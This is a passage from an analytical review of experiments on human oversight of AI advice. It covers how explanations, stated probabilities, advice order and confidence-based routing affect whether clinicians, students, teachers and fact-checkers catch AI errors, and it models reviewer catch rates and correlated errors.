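The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task, because they typed in their own diagnoses and had 445 skin diseases to choose from. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. This is limited evidence that they resisted wrong advice, because their accuracy was already too low to fall much.

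Written explanations also helped the physicians least, raising their accuracy by 17.7 points, about 8 fewer than the AI's prediction alone. Clinicians did best with the prediction alone, as Zewe reports for MIT in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .268).

To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" people among them than among the physicians. But the label covers anyone who was right only on cases where the AI was right, so it doesn't show that someone followed the AI. A physician who ignored the AI completely, and was right 11.5% of the time, would have about a three in four chance of getting all of the two or three cases where the AI was wrong wrong herself, and would probably be labeled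 deferential. People who know less will get the label more often whether or not they follow the AI. The same problem affects the finding that deferential people had lower accuracy before they saw any advice.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, 20 real cases with scans and short histories. One group worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. They scored 12.2 points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2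 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (p = .040).

Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. Their own breakdown gives this little support:

| Share of radiologists' answers that followed GPT-4 | Nearly bare diagnosis | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
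| Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists did much better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list, but no better than with the nearly bare diagnosis. The reasoning's advantage over the nearly bare diagnosis came from cases where the diagnosis was right, especially those where the explanation had a fault. If radiologists had been using the reasoning to decide whether to trust the diagnosis, faults would probably have made them at least a little less likely to follow it. But they followed right diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was faulty. Some may have noticed the fault and seen that it didn't affect the diagnosis, but these rates can't distinguish them from radiologists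 who never noticed it.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 80% of diagnoses right compared with 75% in the nearly bare version. Radiologists follow about nine in ten correct diagnoses, so this difference could account for as much as 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 did equally well in every format, radiologists' accuracy was not significantly different with the reasoning (94.0%) and without it (89.6%). They point out that this comparison excludes the cases where the advice made more of a difference.

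*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* also found a benefit for specialists. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% with the AI's answer alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = .013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. These scores average accuracy on the two kinds of lesion, so a rise could come from following more right answers, catching more wrong ones, or both.

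### Explanations against stated probabilities

An AI can give its probabilities instead of its reasons. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared the two approaches in university students. In their visual task, students had to find the missing panel in each of ten grids of shapes. The AI was right on six of the ten, and 20 students received each form of support.

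When the AI was right, students agreed with it 84.2% of the time if they saw written explanations and 75.8% of the time if they saw its probabilities. When the AI was wrong, students found the correct solution 16.2% of the time with explanations (13 of 80 answers) and 37.5% of the time with probabilities (30 of 80). The difference on wrong answers looks large, although the test across all four kinds of AI support just missed significance (p = .055). The two groups also saw different AIs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the explanations, and an image model trained on these puzzles supplied the probabilities, so one set of wrong answers may have been easier to reject.

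On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the results went the other way. This time 80 students saw answers from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six questions and wrong on four:

| What students saw | Agreed with right AI answers | Corrected wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
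| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

This is the clearest case of explanations helping people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Students with the language model's explanations were the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, but they left more than half of its errors uncorrected. The result also needs to be replicated, because each group had only 20 students and Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, so at least one of those figures is probably a mistake.

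Showing probabilities worked poorly on the LSAT partly because ChatGPT-5 often gave its wrong answers probabilities close to 100%. In the puzzles, the image model often spread its probability over several answers, so students could see when its answer was uncertain.

### Persuasive writing and false trust

If explanations work mainly by persuading, more persuasive ones should do more harm. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants used a short profile to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Before collecting data, Marusich and colleagues expected persuasion to make people rely on the AI more and lower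 their accuracy.

Neither accuracy nor the match between people's confidence and their accuracy changed significantly. People relied on the AI more when they saw an explanation, but only the neutral one increased reliance significantly over the prediction alone. Reliance seemed to level off or fall with the extremely persuasive text, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, which agrees with the dermatology result for lay people. But Marusich and colleagues found this in an analysis they hadn't planned in advance, so it is best treated as support for the dermatology result rather than a second demonstration of it.

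In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, the participants were high school graduates, and the AI answered problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The problems were hard enough that few participants could solve them independently. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, with 25 people in each group:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
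|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuaded people whether or not the answer was right, and that only seeing arguments both for and against helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't really support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so they improved at telling them apart as much as people who saw both sides. Only the two-sided format lowered acceptance of wrong answers, from 54.2% to 46.9%, but each figure is based on about 100 judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

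The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The published rates imply that they found the full reasoning helpful for about 62% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, close to the 4/3 in the software reviewer's example. For explanations arguing for the answer, the figures were about 84% and 82%, a ratio of almost exactly 1, so finding such an explanation helpful was practically no evidence of whether the answer was right.

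### When the evidence is one click away

The people judging exam answers had little to check them against, but Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made checking easy. They showed 208 people eight factual claims, each with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty and two source documents that opened at a click. People could use the AI's verdict or decide that the claim needed more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's certainty, and a third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty.

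| What people saw | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated verdict | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

All three groups separated right verdicts from wrong ones by 37 to 39 points, and the differences between them were not significant. People who saw explanations read less of the evidence but didn't judge noticeably worse. An explanation may therefore save time as a summary, provided people can go back to the documents when something in it seems wrong, as many participants said they did.

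Explanations may still do harm when evidence is available. The experiment by Warren and colleagues included only four wrong verdicts, too few to show much about errors in general. Participants also trusted documents more when they contained statistics, even though they didn't know who had written the documents. The software reviewer has better evidence, because she reads the code that will run.

### Confidence is a separate effect

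Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In a smaller experiment, Cohen and colleagues had 27 students answer each visual puzzle three times: alone, after seeing the AI's answer, and after seeing a written explanation or a heat map. The students were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. With the explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.7% where the AI was wrong and fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%, where it was right. If the software reviewer reacted in the same way, reading the explanation would move her credence closer to 0 or 1 without making her better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

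In the dermatology experiment, when the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the link between confidence and accuracy for lay people but strengthened it for physicians. The physicians' correlation was 0.49 with these explanations, compared with 0.08 when they worked without AI. Yet these explanations raised the physicians' accuracy less than the other kinds did. A physician can therefore judge better how much to trust her own diagnosis without making more correct diagnoses.

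### Why the results disagree

For an overseer, the most important comparison is between AI answers with explanations and AI answers alone. The table gives the difference in percentage points for each experiment that allows this comparison. A positive number means that people with explanations did better, by accepting more right answers or by rejecting or correcting more wrong ones.

| Experiment | Explanation | Right AI answers | Wrong AI answers |
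|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, lay people | Written after the diagnosis | +4.8 | −6.5 |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists | Step-by-step reasoning | +0.7 to +12.8 | −5.4 to +0.2 |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | Written by a language model | +26.7 | +20.0 |
| *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* | The AI's full reasoning | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* | For and against | +7.3 | +7.3 |
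| Warren and colleagues | Of the verdict | +3.3 | −4.0 |

It is fairly well established that explanations from language models make non-experts follow AI answers more often. Xu et al. and Marusich et al. found this in large samples, as did an earlier experiment from 2025. Whether explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones is much less certain. Only the LSAT result shows a large gain on questions the AI got wrong, and it comes from one experiment with 20 people in each group.

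People most often attribute the differences to expertise. In the Columbia statement, Xu argues that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, while for a less experienced person the explanation may become part of the evidence. This is plausible, and the radiologists did reject about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning. But they rejected at least as many when they saw almost no reasoning, so their knowledge alone may have protected them. In the entrance exam study, people who said they already knew how to answer a problem judged the AI's answer correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw only the answer and 63.6% when they also saw its reasoning. For people who couldn't solve the problem, the figures were 46.7% and 58.9%. These groups were small, but they provide no evidence that explanations help the most knowledgeable people most.

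Expertise also can't explain why students gained so much on the LSAT and so little on the puzzles. How easily they could check the explanations accounts for the difference better. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an explanation of its answer, and both the argument and the explanation are in words. In the puzzles, a student had to turn sentences about shapes back into a picture, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes needed help counting the shapes. A student's profile isn't enough to determine whether that student passed a class, so readers of Marusich's explanations had almost nothing to check. Lay people could look for the asymmetry that GPT-4V described in a mole, but they didn't know how much asymmetry is normal. These results fit the idea that explanations help to the extent that people can check them, though none of these experiments varied only how easily people could check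 the explanations. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues remain better evidence for this idea. The software reviewer is most like the LSAT students when she has the code and most like the lay people when she doesn't.

The format of the explanation matters too, but each finding about format rests on one experiment. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses and the top one was wrong, radiologists followed it 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list seems complete, so people stop thinking of possibilities that aren't on it. However, GPT-4 got different cases wrong in each format, and its errors in the list format may have been harder to catch. A software reviewer might be misled in the same way by an AI that lists five possible flaws but omits the real one. Giving arguments for and against an answer is a promising alternative, but the evidence for it is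 the small experiment with entrance exam problems.

### How often the AI is wrong

Studies disagree partly because the experimenters chose different proportions of wrong AI answers. The proportion was half in the fact-checking and entrance exam experiments, 40% in Cohen's puzzle and LSAT comparisons, and 17% in the lay dermatology experiment. An explanation that simply makes people agree with the AI more often will look harmful when half the answers are wrong and helpful when 17% are.

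Among lay participants in the dermatology experiment, written explanations raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong, compared with the AI's answer alone. If these effects were the same at other AI error rates, explanations would raise overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. At the experiment's error rate, 1,000 judgements made with written explanations would include about 40 more correct ones where the AI was right and about 11 fewer where it was wrong. Explanations would do more harm than good only if the errors they added were nearly four times as harmful as the errors they prevented, which is quite possible when some of the added errors are missed cancers.

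The same arithmetic can change which group scores higher. In the puzzles, where the AI was right 60% of the time, students who saw probabilities averaged 60.5% and students who saw explanations averaged about 57%. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and students had reacted in the same way, those who saw explanations would have scored higher, by about 77% to 72%, even though they would have been no better at correcting any particular error.

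All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so none of the experiments tested people with the strongest models of late 2026. People probably wouldn't react to those models in exactly the same way, since they may become less watchful as errors get rarer. The errors would also be different, because a stronger model makes fewer obvious mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to justify their wrong answers more convincingly, which gives some reason to expect the loss on wrong answers to grow.

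### Whether people see the AI first

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's advice. Some diagnosed each image alone, then saw the advice and could revise. Others saw the advice from the start and reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen. For both lay people and physicians, final accuracy was about the same either way.

A larger share of people were classed as deferential when they saw the advice first. The increase averaged 8.4 percentage points among lay people, which was not significant, and was 19.0 points among physicians given written explanations. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, or about 19 in each, the increase among physicians amounts to roughly four people. Xu and colleagues assigned the order at random, so differences in skill should affect this comparison less than the one between physicians and students. But only those who saw the advice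 last still had it in front of them when they gave their final answer, so the two groups differed in more than order.

Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research that seems to favour the opposite order. In that work, a diagnostic system's suggestions improved physicians' accuracy when they came before the physicians had formed a hypothesis, and did little when they came afterwards. Both findings would make sense if early advice has more influence, which would help when the advice is right and harm when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. That is a reasonable precaution for anyone whose job is to catch the AI's errors, but in the evidence so far it changed how many people deferred without measurably changing how often their final answers were right.

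## Whether the overseer's own judgement still adds accuracy

If preemption is right, then once the AI is more accurate than the overseer, her continuing to use her own judgement will make the final answers worse. On the total evidence view, it can still make them better. Researchers can test these predictions by comparing the accuracy of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together.

For the overseer to help, she must know something the AI doesn't, or at least make different mistakes, and she must be able to tell when that matters. Take again the reviewer who is right about 75% of changes and the AI that is right about 90%, with independent errors. In every 100 changes, there are 7.5 where only she is right and 22.5 where only the AI is. Let c be the share of those 7.5 on which she overrides the AI, and s the share of those 22.5. Compared with always following the AI, accuracy changes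 by

7.5c − 22.5s percentage points

If she could always tell who was right, the pair would reach 97.5% accuracy. To improve on the AI's accuracy, she must be more than three times as likely to insist on her own answer when she is right as when she is wrong. If the AI missed only changes that she also missed, the 7.5 percentage points she could add would fall to zero, however well she chose between their answers.

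Now suppose the AI improves to 99% accuracy and the reviewer stays the same. The formula becomes 0.75c − 24.75s, so she must be more than 33 times as likely to insist when she is right as when she is wrong for her insistence to add accuracy. This makes it much harder for her to use her knowledge of code without lowering accuracy.

### People, AI and the two together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. It reported differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination scored 0.46 higher than people alone where people were better than the AI, and 0.54 lower than the AI alone where the AI was better.

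That is close to what preemption predicts, and the experiments resemble the reviewer's job, since in over 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

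*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger review by the researchers who wrote the 2024 review, found the loss again in experiments with generative AI. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction among experiments from 2022 and 2023, which had given some reason to think the loss was fading.

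The second figure is less secure than the first. Only 54 of the 451 experiments measured the AI alone, and leaving out the most unusual ones shrinks the loss to 0.20. AI agents also did the search and extracted the numbers, with only small checks by the researchers. The comparison also puts the combinations at a disadvantage because the better performer is chosen after the results are in and so benefits from any luck, whereas a company has to choose beforehand.

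Large medical trials can look more favourable because they test whether AI helps clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. This is strong evidence that the AI helped the radiologists. But the trial compared AI-supported reading with standard reading and had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's own accuracy.

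People can sometimes add accuracy even when they are not experts. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either unaided students or the model alone.

Experimenters may also have made it unusually hard for people to learn when to trust their own judgement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that only 10 had a condition that told people the right answer after each case. When people saw explanations but no right answers, the human and AI together scored 0.31 below the better of the two alone. When people saw both, the pair scored about 0.30 above, although the uncertainty range included no gain. None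 of the experiments varied feedback on its own, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Still, a reviewer who never learns which releases attackers broke into is unlikely to find out when to act on her doubts.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports a way to use human judgement that beat an AI more accurate than the humans. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, was factually accurate. The AI checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common rating. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with that rating as the AI's confidence.

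The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people, recruited online without regard to fact-checking skill, were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. Jain and colleagues kept the AI's rating wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the people's majority vote for the remaining 280 sentences. On those 280, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so accuracy over the whole set rose from 87.7% to 89.3%.

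The gain is only about 30 sentences, and it may be a little smaller elsewhere because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured it. But the result shows why a person's disagreement with the AI can justify changing the answer in some cases and not in others. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 71.3% of the low-confidence sentences that the AI had got right, and on 61.5% of those it had got wrong. These rates imply that when one of them disagreed with the AI about a low-confidence sentence, the AI was wrong about 58% of the time, often enough to justify changing the answer. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time. If people had disagreed with it at the same rates there, each disagreement would have had the same likelihood ratio, but the AI would have been wrong in only about 15% of the disagreements,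 too few to justify changing its answer.

People didn't have to work out for themselves when to overrule the AI, because that was determined by its confidence. This works only if the confidence is well calibrated, as it was here. A serious drawback for oversight is that no person would ever look at the sentences the AI was confident about, which accounted for about 125 of its roughly 236 errors.

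### What to show the people who get the doubtful cases

Jain and colleagues next asked whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure of, even though it was worse at them than people were. They divided participants among ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group worked alone and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, along with warnings that it might be misleading. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, accuracy depended on whether the AI's own rating was right:

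| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and ratings | 86% | significantly worse than alone |
| Evidence, reasoning, ratings and confidence | 84% | significantly worse than alone |

Search results and quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and ratings gained more accuracy when the AI was right, but lost enough when it was wrong to cancel the gain. Showing the AI's rating and confidence without its reasoning also led people to follow wrong ratings. Showing one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" made no clear difference. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored these arguments because they were twice as long as any other form of help.

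The evidence probably worked better because people could judge a quotation without knowing what the AI had concluded from it. The AI's search could also find a useful page when its reasoning about that page was wrong. The equivalent for the software reviewer would be a list of the functions that handle the file name, with the relevant lines of code but without the AI's verdict.

In a follow-up with more people, the majority vote of those who saw the evidence was correct for 84.5% of the low-confidence sentences. Using their votes for those sentences raised accuracy over the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% using the votes of people without help. Part of that improvement may have come from practice, because people who had already taken part could join the follow-up. In a final round, unaided individuals had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and combining their votes with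 the AI's ratings gave 90.3%. The evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing people the full output with ratings and confidence made them less accurate than they were when working alone.

The result depended on sorting the cases. When people rated every sentence with AI help, they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

### When people know something the AI doesn't

The fact-checkers could search the same web as the AI, but radiologists often have information that an AI lacks, such as the patient's symptoms and laboratory results. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested how much this information helps. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of various abnormalities from chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's history, the probabilities from an AI that had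 only the X-ray, or both. Agarwal and colleagues compared the estimates with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. But seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion, so they had useful information that the AI lacked. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but didn't significantly improve their accuracy on average. It made them more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure.

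Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine the two sources:

log posterior odds = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's output + d × log odds from the radiologist's own evidence

A person who follows Bayes' rule has b and d both equal to 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for any overlap between the AI's evidence and her own. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own evidence (b was smaller than d). They also wrongly treated its output as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray.

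Giving the AI too little weight wastes information, but in this model it can't by itself make a decision worse, because the radiologist's estimate still moves in the right direction and only stops too soon. Counting the same evidence twice can make a decision worse. If an abnormality starts at even odds, and the radiologist and the AI each put it at 60% because of the same faint shadow, she should stay at 60%. Treating the AI's figure as independent raises her estimate to 69%, and giving it half weight still raises it to about 65%.

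This is the mistake that defenders of preemption warn about, but the same experiment is also evidence against their remedy. When Agarwal and colleagues used a statistical formula to combine the AI's output with the radiologists' unaided reports, the result was more accurate than 86% of radiologists, while the AI alone was more accurate than 78%. So the radiologists' judgement contained useful information that the AI's output lacked, but they lost this benefit when they tried to combine the two themselves. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hasn't seen its output. If radiologists combined the two correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI help. The AI dates from 2019, and a stronger one would probably leave less for radiologists to add from the image, but it still wouldn't have a patient's history unless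 someone supplied it.

### What wrong advice does to competent people

In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded mammograms after seeing a suggested grade that they believed came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms they graded correctly:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
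| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong grade most of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading, so they don't show how much of the fall in accuracy came from following bad advice and how much may have come from losing good advice.

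*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does compare AI-assisted with unaided reading, and experience protected readers more. Nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable in both conditions. With only 30 readings per group in each condition, the study shows that some experts can resist false alarms but doesn't establish that experts generally do.

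Training people about AI doesn't seem to be enough either. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). The doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they chose. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the other doctors scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

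Those averages include three cases where both groups received good advice. If the planted errors affected only the other three, the doctors who saw the errors scored about 62% on those cases, roughly 23 points lower than the other doctors. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much of that gap came from bad advice misleading doctors. Some may have worked the cases out themselves, without being biased by the AI, and scored lower only because they didn't have good advice.

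Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of believing that advice comes from an AI. They gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, said to come from either a colleague or an AI. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 for some teachers, so the suggestion was too harsh, and 2 for others, so the suggestion was too lenient.

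When a suggested mark was too harsh, teachers deferred to it more if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. Their marks ended up an average of 1.58 points from the fair mark with the AI label and 1.38 points with the colleague label. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the distance from the fair mark was 22% larger with the AI label. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

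Goulas and colleagues think that teachers let the harsh marks stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the colleague's ability higher than the AI's for both harsh and lenient marks. They also asked about these perceptions only after the teachers had given a mark. The size of the remaining errors may be more worrying for oversight. The suggested mark was three points off and the evidence was on the page, yet the average final mark was still well over a point from the fair one, whether the suggestion was attributed to the AI or to a colleague. Some teachers may have had reasons for not simply counting correct answers, but a reviewer who treats an AI's suggestion as a starting point could also correct it too little.

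### Rejecting good advice

The mammography figures also suggest under-reliance, since radiologists gave a different grade about a fifth of the time even when the suggested one was right. The fact-checkers behaved similarly. Even with the form of help that made them most likely to follow the AI, they were wrong on 14% of the low-confidence sentences it had rated correctly.

A 2024 trial of GPT-4 suggests that the loss can be much larger. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors worked through up to six written cases. Half of the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. They scored 76% and the other doctors scored 74%, not a significant difference, while the model alone scored 92%. Some doctors may have read the model's answer and rejected it, and others may never have asked it a useful question, but we can't tell which from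 the scores.

The same people can therefore both over-rely and under-rely on the AI, and a general instruction to trust it more or less can't fix both problems. If telling the software reviewer to be more sceptical made her doubt her own weak objections, s in the formula above would fall. If it made her doubt the AI, both c and s would rise, and with an AI that is right 90% of the time, she would become less accurate unless c rose more than three times as much as s.

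### Where each view's prediction held

Human input lowered accuracy, as preemption predicts, mainly when the AI was clearly better at the task and a person saw its verdict before making the final decision. The fake hotel reviews are a clear example, and the pooled results suggest this is common. In such cases, a company that cared only about average accuracy would do better to use the AI's verdict unchanged.

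The total evidence view was right that a less accurate person can still add something. Radiologists had useful information from patients' histories, and untrained fact-checkers beat a generally better AI on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. But on this view an overseer should weigh the AI's judgement with her own reasons, and people often did this badly. Gains were more reliable when the person judged independently and a rule, such as a confidence threshold or a statistical formula, determined how much each judgement counted. Berger and colleagues note that combining independent judgements statistically is a well-documented way to beat both the person and the AI. For the software company, this means recording the reviewer's first judgement and using past results to decide how much it should count, instead of asking her to give a final credence after she has seen the AI's verdict.

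The fact-checkers did best with quotations they could assess for themselves, which gives some support to the view that an explanation counts only as far as the overseer can check it. But it is risky to rely on that ability alone, because many of the teachers left part of the error in place even with a complete list of right and wrong answers in front of them.

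## How revising beliefs can weaken independent oversight

A company may want its reviewer to judge each change correctly or to catch the AI's mistakes, and these aims can conflict. In the earlier example, the reviewer is right about 75% of changes and the AI is right about 90%, with independent errors. In 1,000 changes the AI makes 100 mistakes, and the reviewer, working alone, catches 75 of them, a catch rate of 75%. If she copies the AI's verdict every time, her accuracy rises to 90% and her catch rate falls to zero. If she copies it on a random half of the changes, her accuracy is 82.5% and her catch rate is 37.5%. Each point of accuracy she gains this way lowers her catch rate by five points.

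This can happen even if she is diligent and unbiased. When she and the AI disagree, the AI is right three times in four, so she should side with it. The only remaining sign of her disagreement is then her lower confidence in the verdict. If the company asks her only which verdict she thinks is right, it never learns which changes worried her.

A reviewer who copies the AI's judgments wastes useful information. Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on 300 of every 1,000 changes, and a second reviewer, who is right about 90% of disputed changes, settles those disagreements. She gets 30 of them wrong, and another 25 mistakes go unnoticed because the first reviewer and the AI both made them. That leaves 55 mistakes, compared with 100 for the AI alone. If the first reviewer had copied the AI, there would have been no disagreements to settle and all 100 mistakes would have remained.

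### When the reviewer and the AI make the same mistakes

A reviewer who never copies the AI may still miss most of its errors, if she tends to go wrong on the same changes. Let a be the AI's error rate, b the reviewer's, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 when the errors are independent. Then

P(both err) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

catch rate = 1 − P(both err) / a

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.25, the square root is about 0.13. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both err is 0.025 + 0.065, or 9%. Since the AI errs on only 10% of changes, the reviewer catches about a tenth of its mistakes. The table also shows what happens if the second reviewer settles the disagreements, again getting 90% of them right:

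| Correlation | Catch rate | Disagreements per 1,000 changes | Mistakes left after the second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 300 | 55 |
| 0.25 | 43% | 235 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 170 | 107 |

The first reviewer judges 75% of changes correctly in every row, so the problem can't be detected from her accuracy. At a correlation of 0.5, the two-stage review leaves more mistakes than using the AI alone. Her agreement with the AI is also no reason to trust its judgment more, because when they agree, they are right 89% of the time, slightly less often than the AI is overall.

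Some correlation between a reviewer's errors and an AI's is unavoidable, because some flaws are hard for anyone to see. A reviewer and an AI that learned from the same public code will probably share some blind spots too. Seeing the AI's output makes their errors more correlated. In Google DeepMind's experiment, fact-checkers who saw the AI's reasoning and ratings did worse than unaided people on sentences the AI had got wrong.

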